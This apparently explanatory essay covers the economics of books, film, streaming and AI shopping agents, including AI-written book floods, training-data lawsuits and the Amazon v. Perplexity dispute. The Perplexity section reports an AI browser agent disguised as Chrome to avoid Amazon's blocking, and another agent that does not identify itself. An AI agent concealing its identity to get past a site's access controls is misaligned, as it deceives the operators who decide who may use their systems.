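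A store also needs any one publisher's catalog less than a streaming service needs Universal's. Music subscribers pay for access to everything, but book buyers usually pay for one title at a time. A reader who can't find a particular thriller may buy a different one and keep shopping at the same store.

Amazon's subscription service, Kindle Unlimited, lets members borrow as many of its e-books as they like. The largest publishers have mostly kept their books out of it, which stops it from becoming a Spotify for books. Self-publishing authors have less choice. Amazon has required those who enroll an e-book to sell it nowhere else, and it pays them by the number of pages read, out of a fund whose size it sets each month. Musicians who release their own work, by contrast, can be on every major streaming service at once.

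Book publishing now has a huge number of self-publishing authors, five large publishers and one main store, Amazon. It is hard to say how they divide the profit, because Amazon doesn't report what it earns from books. Self-publishing authors keep a larger share of each sale than authors with a publisher do, but many sell very little. It is clearer who has the power to set terms. Publishers have kept control of most of their e-book prices, while self-publishing authors have to accept Amazon's rules or lose access to most e-book buyers.

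### A flood of AI-written books

AI has now made writing easier too. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, find that monthly e-book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI-generated text. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 to more than 300,000, and more than fivefold in some categories, such as travel, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026).

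Reimers and Waldfogel studied whether anyone reads these books, using a sample of 333,000 e-books that represents the roughly 10 million released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. They measured how much people read a book by its number of reader ratings, adjusted for the book's age. The average new book is now read less and rated lower. But so many more books come out that the 200th most popular new release in a category, for example, is better than it used to be. The top 100 are about as good as before.

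The study's estimate of the benefit to readers has shrunk over successive versions. The January version, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, suggested that AI could eventually raise the value readers get from books by a quarter to a half. By May the estimate was about 5%, or 10% if releases stayed at their peak, and the latest version describes the gain only as modest. One would expect a small gain if AI adds many books that a few people like but hardly any that millions do.

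Books with AI text are less popular mostly because of who writes them, and the text itself explains little of the difference. People who started publishing after language models arrived tend to write less popular books. Established authors have used AI to release more books while still writing as many without it as before.

Authors' output has held up, but their income per book may not have. For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction released since January 2023, and matched the books to daily Amazon sales. Books with more than 25% AI text were 20% of the sample but brought in 11% of the revenue. These books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one earned $643,000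 before Amazon's cut.

The number of books in the sample that sold in a given quarter grew about 19-fold by early 2026, while revenue grew about ninefold. This comparison exaggerates the fall in revenue per book because the sample starts with brand-new books and later includes many older ones, which usually sell less. A fairer comparison includes only sales before release and in the first 90 days after it. On this measure, books without AI text released in 2025 earned less than those released in 2023 in seven of eight genres.

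Fantasy and horror were the exception, with revenue per book rising 35%. AI text had spread latest and least there, which fits the idea that AI-written books take sales from other authors. A change in readers' tastes could also explain the increase. AI detectors add further uncertainty. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that their accuracy depends heavily on how someone produced the text.

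Books without AI text lost more ground in genres where more titles were on Kindle Unlimited. Borrowing another book costs a subscriber nothing extra, so readers may be more willing to try an unknown author. Every page they read in an AI-written book also takes money from the fund that pays other authors.

Amazon could limit the number of new books but has done so only lightly. In September 2023 it set a limit of three new titles a day for each account, which still allows more than a thousand a year. The author known as Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 romance novels in one year under 21 pen names, far fewer than the limit allows. Those novels sold about 50,000 copies, or around 250 each. Amazon earns a commission whichever book sells, so it has less reason than authors do to keep the number down. It also asks authors to tell it when they use AI to generate text, but it hasn't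 required them to tell readers. None of the books that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied included a disclosure about AI-generated text.

This may give publishers back some of their old role. If readers can't tell what they are buying, a publisher's name could reassure them that somebody has checked. But publishers make mistakes too. In 2026 Hachette canceled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an independent analysis found that it was largely AI-generated.

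### Who owns the books that AI learns from

Authors and publishers also own the rights to books, which AI developers want as training data because they contain long stretches of well-edited writing. The AI company Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and three authors sued it in 2024.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that training AI on books was fair use, which copyright law allows without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, about $3,000 per book, and another judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of an American copyright case.

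Authors and publishers claimed payment for 91% of the 482,460 eligible books, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. By default, a book's author and publisher split the money equally, so an author with a publisher gets about $1,500, while a self-published author gets the full amount. Many books were ineligible because nobody had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. In some cases this was the publisher's failure, and Macmillan offered to compensate its authors for the lost payment.

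The settlement is a weak basis for future bargaining because it punishes piracy and does not set a price for training. In 2024 Anthropic asked major publishers about licenses but didn't pursue the talks. It then bought millions of printed books, many of them secondhand, and cut off their bindings to scan the pages. The court also considered this scanning fair use. If other courts agree, a publisher that refuses to license a book for training can't stop an AI company from buying a secondhand copy for a few dollars and training on it. Copyright would still protect the book against piracy and the sale of unauthorized copies, but it would give the owner little control over training.

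Books also give their owners less bargaining power than famous recordings give the record labels, because a developer that can't get one well-written novel can usually train on others. Even a large publisher's refusal would matter less if thousands of other books could replace the ones it withheld. The court noted that Anthropic could have avoided using books like the plaintiffs', for example by paying staff to write good examples, though this would have cost more. That extra cost limits how much a developer would be willing to pay for a license.

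Courts have not settled whether training AI on books is fair use. The ruling on training applied only to the three authors who sued, and there are dozens of similar cases. In one of them, *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that training might not be fair use if it lets AI flood the market with competing books, but found that the authors had not provided evidence of this. Chakrabarty and colleagues present their results as such evidence. A major publisher, which could benefit from a ruling against fair use, supplied their sales data, and the study can't show how much of the lost revenue is due to training on books without permission. If courts accept the argument anyway, AI developers may have to negotiate with authors and publishers even over books the developers bought legally.

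## Film and television after streaming

A Hollywood film used to reach its audience through several kinds of business. A studio paid for and made the film. A distributor, usually part of the same studio, advertised it and rented it to cinemas, which kept roughly half the ticket money. The film then moved to video shops, cable channels and finally broadcast television.

American law kept some of these stages apart. Five studios owned many of the best cinemas but had to sell them after the Supreme Court ruled against the studios in 1948. From 1970 until the mid-1990s, federal rules also limited the big broadcast networks' ownership of the entertainment programs they showed. No similar rule stops a streaming service from making what it shows.

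Digitization made films cheap to shoot and deliver. *Cinematic Explosion* (Waldfogel 2015) puts the price of a professional film camera before 2000 at about $250,000. By 2008, a digital camera good enough for professional work cost $2,000, and the actor and director Ed Burns made *Newlyweds* (2011) for $9,000. Editing moved to ordinary computers, and films no longer needed cinemas to reach viewers. Stars, elaborate effects and advertising stayed expensive, and the major studios still spent around $100 million to produce an average film.

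### Seven thousand films a year

Waldfogel counted American films in the online database IMDb and found a few hundred in 1980, about 2,000 a year just before 2000, and nearly 7,000 in 2012. The major studios released about 150 to 250 a year throughout, so almost all the growth came from elsewhere. Some of the apparent growth could be because IMDb lists obscure new films more thoroughly than obscure old ones. As a check, Waldfogel looked at submissions to the Sundance Film Festival, which charges an entry fee. They rose from 1,285 in 2004 to 2,021 in 2008.

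Most of these films reached few people. Of the roughly 6,000 made in 2010, only 534 played in cinemas, and by late 2013 about a fifth were on sale at Amazon, the easiest large outlet to get into. But independent films made up a growing share of the successful films.

| Independent share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cinema revenue | about 20% (2005) | over 40% (2012) |
| Weekly top 20 DVDs | 20% (2000) | 50% (2012) |
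| Films shown on television | 40% (released in 2000) | two thirds (released 2006–2009) |
| Each year's top 50 on the streaming store Vudu | about 15% (released 1980–2005) | 40% (released in 2010) |

Waldfogel counted a film as independent if none of eight big studios helped produce it, so *The Hunger Games* (2012), which Lionsgate made for about $80 million, counts. The old studios clearly lost ground, but not necessarily to people with $2,000 cameras. The mix of genres also fits this. Action films made up a quarter of the 200 most popular films of the year in both 1980 and 2012, even though their share of all films fell from a quarter to 11%. Over the same period, dramas, which cost less to make, rose from 18% to 30% of all films.

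Waldfogel first judged quality by critics' scores. The number of films scoring at least 87 out of 100 on the review site Rotten Tomatoes rose from about 35 a year in the 1990s to about 80 a year after 2003. Independents made roughly a third of the critics' favorites in the 1980s and more than 80% after 2000. Some of the increase may come from bloggers reviewing many films that newspapers ignored, rather than from a change in the films themselves.

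The other measure was how often television channels showed films from each release year, based on broadcasts between 2009 and 2013 and adjusted for the films' age. Films from 2000 appeared about 2.7 times as often as films from 1990. These figures count all the films from each year, so the increase partly reflects the larger number of films, and channels also choose films because they are cheap. The measure slipped for films released after 2006 but stayed above its level before the mid-1990s. Together the two measures are good evidence that cheap entry did not make films worse, and reasonable evidence that it gave viewers more good ones.

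### How Netflix became a producer

When Netflix rented DVDs by mail, it needed nobody's permission, because American law lets anyone who buys a disc rent it out. Streaming, which Netflix started in 2007, required a license from whoever owned the film. Streaming made delivery cheaper for Netflix but let the studios shut it out, which they couldn't do before.

A 2008 deal with the cable channel Starz gave Netflix recent Disney and Sony films for a reported $30 million a year. Three years later, Netflix reportedly offered about ten times as much to renew the deal, but the talks failed and the films left the service in early 2012. Netflix could then get few recent studio films. In Waldfogel's snapshot of its catalog from August 2013, the major studios had made about half of the films from 1980 but less than a tenth of those released since 2000.

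This was hold-up, since Netflix had already spent heavily on software and on attracting subscribers, both of which were worth little without programs to watch. It responded by paying for new programs, including the political drama *House of Cards*, which premiered in February 2013. Netflix had committed a reported $100 million to two seasons of it in 2011. By 2024 it was spending about $17 billion a year on programs of all kinds. Titles that Netflix calls originals made up 55% of viewing on the service in the first half of 2023.

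The property-rights theory predicts this move, but the dates also allow another explanation. Netflix ordered *House of Cards* before the talks with Starz broke down, so it was either anticipating hold-up or looking for something that rivals didn't have. An outside company, Media Rights Capital, produced and owned the series, and Netflix bought only the exclusive right to show it first. Netflix began to own big series outright in 2016, with *Stranger Things*. The 55% therefore includes programs that belong to other firms.

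An exclusive license keeps a series away from rivals, but a streaming service that owns the series can also use it in ways a license might not cover. In November 2022 Netflix introduced a cheaper subscription with advertisements, which many of its licenses did not cover. It could include the series it owned without asking anyone, but it needed the studios' permission for titles under those licenses, and at first between 5% and 10% of its titles were missing from the cheaper plan.

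The theory also predicts a drawback, because people who don't own their work have less reason to put extra effort into it. Netflix usually pays producers their costs plus a fixed premium and keeps the later profits. The Korean series *Squid Game* cost about $21 million, and Netflix valued it at about $900 million, according to internal figures leaked in 2021. Its creator, Hwang Dong-hyuk, said that Netflix had paid him what the original contract promised, without a bonus. But a fixed premium protects the makers of the many series that fail. After a strike in 2023, American screenwriters won bonuses for streaming hits and access to some of the viewing figures that determine those bonuses.

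### What it cost the studios to do the same

The studios moved into distribution while Netflix was moving into production. Disney announced in 2017 that it would stop supplying new films to Netflix, and it launched Disney+ in November 2019. HBO Max and Peacock followed in 2020 and Paramount+ in 2021. NBCUniversal committed $500 million to show the comedy *The Office* on Peacock for five years, although one of its own studios had made it. Netflix was the other bidder, so NBCUniversal gave up money that a competitor would have paid.

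Disney's streaming business lost about $4 billion in its 2022 financial year, and more than $11 billion in total before its first quarterly profit in 2024. Peacock lost about $2.7 billion in 2023. The studios owned some of the world's best-known films, but they had few subscribers to share the cost of new productions. A $100 million series costs 33 cents per subscriber for a service with 300 million subscribers, about the size of Netflix in 2024, and $2.50 per subscriber for a service with 40 million.

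Several studios then went back to licensing. NBCUniversal's legal drama *Suits* became the most-streamed series in the United States in 2023, four years after its last episode, mostly because Netflix was showing it. The US Department of Justice found in 2026 that studios such as Paramount typically move a program from one service to another as each license ends, to reach more viewers. A studio can always withhold its catalog, but doing so is profitable only if its own service can earn more from the programs than a competitor would pay for them.

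### YouTube's many producers

YouTube makes almost none of its own programs, yet it is the most-watched service on American television. It had 15.8% of TV viewing time in August 2026, about twice Netflix's 7.7%, according to *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge* (Rijo, 2026). All streaming had 49.6%, compared with 18.9% for cable and 17.5% for broadcast television. These figures from the research firm Nielsen cover only television sets, so they leave out viewing on phones. They also measure time rather than revenue, and an hour of a home-repair video may earn far less than an hour of a new drama.

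Anyone can upload a video to YouTube. A creator with at least 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year can apply for a share of the advertising money, which is 55% for ordinary videos and 45% for short ones. YouTube pays no advance, so if an ordinary video costs $2,000 to make and brings in $1,000 from advertisements, YouTube keeps $450, and the creator gets $550 and bears the whole $1,450 loss.

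YouTube began releasing its own paid series in 2016 but mostly gave up in 2022, and *Cobra Kai*, one of its biggest hits, moved to Netflix. The property-rights theory can explain why owning programs was worth more to Netflix than to YouTube. Netflix could lose a large part of its catalog in one negotiation, whereas YouTube has millions of suppliers and would lose hardly any viewers if one channel left.

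Creators, by contrast, have little bargaining power with YouTube. They can post the same videos elsewhere, but they would lose their subscribers and YouTube's recommendations. YouTube can also change what it recommends or which videos may carry advertisements, even if creators object. Online video resembles the candle market more than music does, because it has a huge number of makers and one company controls how most of them reach buyers. However, the revenue split has been stable for years, and creators' 55% share is more than many musicians get from a label.

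### The contest for Warner Bros. Discovery

In December 2025 Netflix agreed to buy the studios and streaming business of Warner Bros. Discovery, which owned HBO, the Harry Potter films and cable channels such as CNN. Paramount, which the production company Skydance had bought a few months earlier, offered cash for the whole company, including the cable channels. Netflix declined to match Paramount's final offer. Paramount's merger with Warner Bros. Discovery closed on October 6, 2026, at a value of $110 billion including debt (Manfredi, 2026, *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery's $110 Billion Merger Closes*).

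This outcome leaves streaming less concentrated than if Netflix had won Warner. In Nielsen's August figures, Netflix has 35% of viewing among the six largest companies with subscription services, and Paramount and Warner together have 17%. Netflix and Warner together would have had about 41%. These percentages are rough because Paramount's share includes its free service, Pluto TV.

The Department of Justice approved the merger of Paramount and Warner in June. It found that the two could compete harder together because they had entered streaming late and had fewer subscribers than the three largest services. The approval doesn't depend on competition from YouTube, which the department did not treat as a substitute for a subscription service. For cinema films, the department pointed to recent hits from outside the old studios, such as Amazon's *Project Hail Mary* and A24's *Backrooms*. Amazon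 shows that a newcomer can succeed in cinemas, but it has another very large business to pay for its films.

Twelve states sued in July to block the merger, mainly over its effects on cinemas and cable. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit to Block $110 Billion Warner Bros./Paramount Merger* (2026), the combined company would distribute about 27% of films in wide release, and four distributors would control 86% of them. The four would have more than 90% of expected blockbusters. The merger would also take away a cinema's option of giving its best screens to a rival Paramount film when it dislikes Warner's terms. Reich (2026) explains in *Cinema United Didn't Back the Paramount-Warner Merger* that small cinemas had the most to fear because they lack the leverage to negotiate their own protections.

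The states settled with Paramount in September. Under the terms listed in *Judge approves Paramount's settlement with states over Warner buyout* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), Paramount must release 30 films a year in cinemas for two years and 32 a year for the next three. If it falls short, it must sell Miramax Studios and pay $30 million for each missing film. But it has to produce or co-produce only half of the films, and its chief executive, David Ellison, had promised 30 a year before the states sued.

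For five years, Paramount must also negotiate with cable companies separately for its own channels and for Warner's. Suppose a cable company would lose 5% of its customers without Paramount's channels and 5% without Warner's, but 15% without both, because many people would put up with losing one set but not both. An owner who can withdraw everything at once can demand much more than two separate owners could. But the same people will profit from both negotiations, which weakens the remedy. Opponents of the merger called the settlement toothless.

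In Europe the problem was a joint venture through which Paramount and Universal distribute films to cinemas in several countries. The European Commission says in *Commission approves Paramount's acquisition of Warner, subject to conditions* that adding Warner's films would have meant worse terms for cinemas. Paramount agreed to leave the venture in Europe and not to distribute films jointly with Universal there for ten years. Unlike most of the American terms, these change who controls the films' distribution.

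### Why film integrated and music licensed

Netflix could replace a withdrawn catalog with new programs, because most people watch a series once and then want another. People play the same songs for decades, so Spotify couldn't replace the labels' famous recordings with its own music.

Exclusivity also works better in film than in music. A household may pay for Netflix to watch one series and Disney+ to watch another, but few people would pay for three music services to hear three labels. The major labels learned this in 2001, when they opened two rival subscription services, Pressplay and MusicNet, which lacked much of each other's music and attracted few customers.

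Production costs also explain part of the difference. A big series needs tens of millions of dollars before anyone has seen it, and a company that pays the full cost can insist on owning the series. A song costs so little to record that its maker has less reason to give up ownership in exchange for funding.

Shooting, editing and delivering a film became cheap, but famous characters, money for expensive productions and regular audiences stayed scarce. The studios own most of the characters, while Netflix and YouTube have the largest regular audiences. Far more people make films and videos than in 1980, but the number of old studios has fallen from six to four since 2019, because Disney bought most of Fox and Paramount later bought Warner.

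Profit has moved toward the companies with the largest audiences. Netflix made an operating profit of about $10.4 billion in 2024, while Disney's streaming business made roughly $0.1 billion in its 2024 financial year. Google, which owns YouTube, doesn't publish YouTube's profit. It is less clear who holds the power to exclude. Studios can still withhold a famous series from Netflix, but Netflix can now manage without it, and an independent filmmaker usually needs one of the big services more than any of them needs the film.

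Companies are still trying to control distribution. In June 2026 Fox was planning to buy Roku, whose software runs many American television sets and shows viewers a choice of services when they switch on. Together the two would have had 9.9% of TV viewing, according to MediaPost's *Nielsen* (2026).

### What generative video has changed

Generative video, which AI produces from a written description or a few images, has so far made particular shots much cheaper. Netflix used it in the Argentine series *El Eternauta* to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said in July 2025 that the shot took a tenth of the usual time and that the series' budget wouldn't have covered it otherwise. Studios rarely publish what their effects cost, so much of the evidence comes from companies' own accounts of single scenes.

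A saving of this size on effects cuts the whole budget by a smaller percentage. If a $100 million film spends $30 million on effects and AI cuts that by 90%, the film still costs $73 million. The saving matters more to a small producer who previously couldn't afford the scene. Cheap effects could therefore help small producers make action films, as cheap cameras helped them make dramas, though a famous cast and a worldwide advertising campaign would cost as much as before.

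Studios have tried both licensing and lawsuits. In September 2024 Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a custom model on its films for the studio's own use. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters, and Warner followed in September. That December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI's video app Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The license did not cover actors' faces or voices. The arrangement collapsed in March 2026, when OpenAI decided to close Sora.

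A company developing an AI video model can train on other footage if one studio refuses to license its films, but it can't legally sell clips of Darth Vader without Disney's permission. Famous characters therefore give a studio more bargaining power than a large stock of film does. Most YouTube creators own nothing comparable, and when they upload videos they accept terms that give YouTube broad rights to use them. In 2025 Google confirmed that it trains its video models on some YouTube videos. Because it doesn't have to negotiate with each creator, Google can use the videos it distributes to build a tool that competes with the people who made them.

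## Shopping agents and online stores

Amazon's power over sellers comes largely from owning the search box where many people start looking for a product. A shopping agent gives people another place to start. A shopper can ask it for a quiet kettle under $40, and it searches several stores, compares what it finds and, with permission, pays. This could weaken Amazon's power, or make the agent's owner the new gatekeeper.

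Agents like this reached a large audience in the fall of 2026. Meta announced its personal agent, Muse, on September 8 (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). Six weeks later, more than 10 million people had used it, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, the same month for people paying $100 a month. It opened them to $20 subscribers on December 2 (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Both companies' agents can shop, but they also do other chores, so the number of users is a poor measure of how much people buy through them.

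### How stores profit from short attention spans

Online stores earn money from advertising as well as from the margin or commission on each sale. Amazon's advertising revenue exceeded $68 billion in 2025, and much of it came from sellers who paid to appear near the top of its search results.

Suppose a seller pays $1 whenever someone clicks on its sponsored kettle, and one click in ten leads to a sale. Advertising then costs $10 per kettle sold. The seller accepts this because few shoppers look past the first page. An agent can read all 200 listings, so a better kettle on the ninth page could still be chosen, and a place at the top is worth less. The agent may even click on the advertisement, and the seller pays $1 for that click too. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to resist advertising that carries no useful information, though an advertisement for a real price cut could still influence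 them.

Stores also earn money from customers who aren't paying attention. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US government accusations that it had signed people up for Prime without their clear consent and made it hard to cancel. An agent that reads every checkout page and keeps track of every subscription would make such practices less profitable. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a related case, in which a Dot notices that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper and, once the owner approves, requests a refund under the store's price-match policy.

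Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, expects agents to affect prices by making customers somewhat more rational, in notes published by Cowen (2026) in *The economics of agents*. This would change who pays for what, because companies can now spend months designing an offer that a customer considers for a few seconds, such as overpriced insurance at the end of a flight booking.

Coupons, for example, let a store charge two prices for the same product. Suppose a coat costs $100, or $80 with a coupon that half the customers bother to find. The store then receives an average of $90 per coat. If agents find the coupon for every customer, the store receives only $80 per coat. It may then drop the coupon and charge everyone $90, which helps people who never looked for coupons and hurts those who did.

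Forgotten subscriptions have a similar effect. If 100 people pay $10 a month for a service but only 80 use it, and each user costs $12 to serve, the service takes in $1,000 and spends $960. Once agents cancel the 20 unused subscriptions, revenue falls to $800, and the price has to rise above $12 to make a profit. Collison says it is unclear who will gain overall from changes like these.

Collison is more confident that agents will reward good products. Better products often lose to familiar ones because buyers never hear of them, and Collison asks how markets would look if people spent at least ten hours researching every purchase. Information about quality would become more valuable, which could help stores as well as manufacturers. Amazon, for example, knows how often customers return each product, and it can keep that information from other companies' agents.

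Stripe earns money when people pay online and works with both Meta and OpenAI, so Collison stands to gain if agents do well. But according to the notes, most of the argument depends on agents acting in the consumer's interest.

### The store's agent or the shopper's own

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bowling-shoe" agents, which a store provides, from "bring-your-own" agents, which shoppers bring with them. The terms come from bowling alleys, which rent out shoes, though serious players bring their own. Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus is a bowling-shoe agent, while Muse and Dots are bring-your-own agents when they shop at someone else's store.

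A store's own agent is easy to use and may have data on stock, delivery times and past orders. It may also steer customers toward products that earn the store more, and the store has little reason to let it mention that a competitor is cheaper. A shopper's own agent can compare stores and use what it has learned about the shopper at each of them, but stores may slow it down or give it less information. An agent that specializes in one kind of purchase, such as travel, might handle it better than a general agent, but the shopper would need other agents for everything else.

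Shoppers who bring an agent to an online store won't necessarily control it, because hardly anyone will build their own. Shahidi and colleagues expect developers to offer agents for free with advertising, bundle them with other products, or sell better versions by subscription. One of the paper's authors works for Amazon, though the paper's warnings about steering apply to Amazon as much as to anyone.

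How an agent makes money affects whose interests it serves. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, and *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps do. Suppose one store sells headphones for $100 and pays the agent's owner 2%, while another sells the same pair for $105 and pays 8%. The owner earns $2.00 from the first store and $8.40 from the second, so it makes $6.40 more by steering the shopper to the store that charges $5 more. Charging every store the same percentage would remove most of this incentive, but the owner would still earn nothing from a store that refused to pay.

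A subscription gives the agent's owner a better reason to please the shopper, as long as it covers the cost of running the agent. OpenAI has reduced that cost by sending simpler tasks to cheaper models. According to Forlini, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. But the company reportedly expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, so it has good reason to seek other income from shopping.

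### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first big legal fight over shopping agents began with Comet, a web browser from the AI startup Perplexity. When a user asks Comet's optional assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The assistant works inside the user's Amazon account, but Perplexity's servers never connect directly to Amazon's.

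A browser normally identifies itself to a website with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the assistant, which made the assistant harder for Amazon to block. In its complaint, Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*. Amazon had told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's agents weren't welcome.

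Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without permission, obtained information, and caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Amazon's claimed losses included the hours its employees spent on tools to detect and block Comet. According to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026), Perplexity answered that Amazon was trying to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements. Amazon said it was worried about security and a worse shopping experience.

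Amazon won a court order against Perplexity on March 9, 2026. Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon while the case continued and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended the order about a week later and overturned it on August 4.

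The appeal depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote that the user had accessed them, using the assistant as a tool. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves count as access. The court was also reluctant to interpret a criminal law broadly, because under Amazon's reading, ordinary shoppers might have faced charges for helping Perplexity gain access.

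The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but people choose to use it and may not blame Amazon for its mistakes. Amazon's expert described only one security risk that involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. In August Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10.

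This was a limited victory for shopping agents. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on these facts, and it left open other claims and cases in which the agent's developer has more control. It also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms its customers agree to. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon turned to those terms in an amended complaint on September 21, so the dispute continues under contract law.

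Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the agent. Shoppers saw a message that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions they had accepted. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and ignores the personalized parts of Amazon's pages. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

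In property-rights terms, Perplexity won protection from one law but no right to use Amazon's store. Amazon can still try to detect agents and shut them out. It could also threaten to close the accounts of people who use them, which would be powerful against someone whose Kindle books and Prime membership are tied to their account. The agent's owner can offer such a customer little in return, because it can't deliver Amazon's goods without Amazon.

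Amazon compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The principle is reasonable, but Amazon hasn't always followed it. Its own agent, Buy for Me, buys goods from other companies' websites. In January 2026 small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Amazon replied that they could opt out.

### Stores that admit agents, and the protocols they use

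Other stores have made different choices. Since February 2026, eBay's terms have banned agents that buy without its permission. Walmart made agreements with OpenAI in 2025 and Google in 2026. Etsy was the first marketplace to let people buy its sellers' goods inside ChatGPT.

Part of the explanation is that a store has more to lose from agents if people already visit it out of habit. For example, 60 of every 100 shoppers might go straight to the largest store and 10 to a smaller one. If agents chose only on price and quality, they might send 40 shoppers to each, so the largest store would lose 20 and the smaller one would gain 30. Blocking agents therefore makes sense for the largest store, unless shoppers like their agents enough to switch to stores that allow them.

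Stores and agents also need a common way to exchange product details, orders and payments. Several groups of companies have published protocols, or technical rules, for this.

| Protocol | Who introduced it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (2025) | OpenAI and Stripe | lets an agent place an order and pass on payment details |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) | Google, with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart | covers a purchase from product search to support after the sale |
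| Agent Payments Protocol (2025) | Google, with payment companies and others | records what the shopper authorized |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (2025) | Visa, with Cloudflare | lets a store check which agent is visiting |

Under OpenAI and Stripe's protocol, the agent sends the store an order, and the store replies with the total, including tax and delivery. When the shopper approves, the agent sends the store a payment credential that works only at that store and only up to a set amount. The store charges it and ships the goods. The store remains the legal seller, so it handles returns.

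Google's payment protocol turns a shopper's instructions to an agent into a digitally signed record. If someone tells an agent to buy two concert tickets for no more than $150 and it buys three, a bank can compare the record with the purchase when deciding who should bear the loss. This makes part of the contract between a shopper and an agent easier to check and enforce.

Anyone can adopt these published rules, but doing so doesn't in itself bring a seller customers, because OpenAI still decides which products ChatGPT shows and Google decides what appears in its own AI services. A store with tools for identifying agents can recognize Muse and then let it in, charge it or turn it away.

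Stores have kept some bargaining power by handling the checkout themselves. In September 2025, OpenAI began to let people buy without leaving ChatGPT, but in March 2026 it moved away from this and let merchants take the payment. Walmart had found that people bought about three times as often when they clicked through to its website. Shoppers may have trusted the familiar checkout more, or wanted to add other items to their basket. Either way, they were willing to search in ChatGPT and still buy on the store's site.

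### What agents buy, and who gets the better deal

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how agents choose products by asking AI models to buy everyday items from a mock online store. They randomly changed each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels to measure each factor's effect separately.

The agents generally preferred lower prices and better ratings, but the strength of these preferences varied by model. They were less likely to choose a product labeled as sponsored and more likely to choose one the store had endorsed, which could hurt stores that sell advertisements and help those that can sell endorsements. A product's position on the page also affected their choices. The first models tested favored the top row but differed in which column they favored, so no single position was best for every agent.

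In another test, an AI agent working for a seller made small changes to a product's description, and some of the changes substantially raised the product's share of purchases. Sellers who now pay for a place at the top of search results may instead pay for wording that makes a popular model more likely to choose their products. When that model changes, a seller could suddenly lose customers even if the product and its price stay the same.

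Newer models made fewer of the simplest mistakes, such as failing to choose the cheaper of two otherwise identical products. But models still favored different products, and some concentrated their purchases on a few. Collison's notes also raise the question of whether agents will all settle on one best product or find something different for each person. The experiment suggests that buyers could also end up with the same product merely because their agents use the same model and share its quirks.

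Microsoft researchers simulated a whole market in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). One hundred agents acting for customers dealt with 300 acting for businesses such as restaurants and home contractors. The customers' agents searched, asked for offers and paid. The researchers knew what each customer wanted and how much it was worth to them, so they could calculate how much each customer gained.

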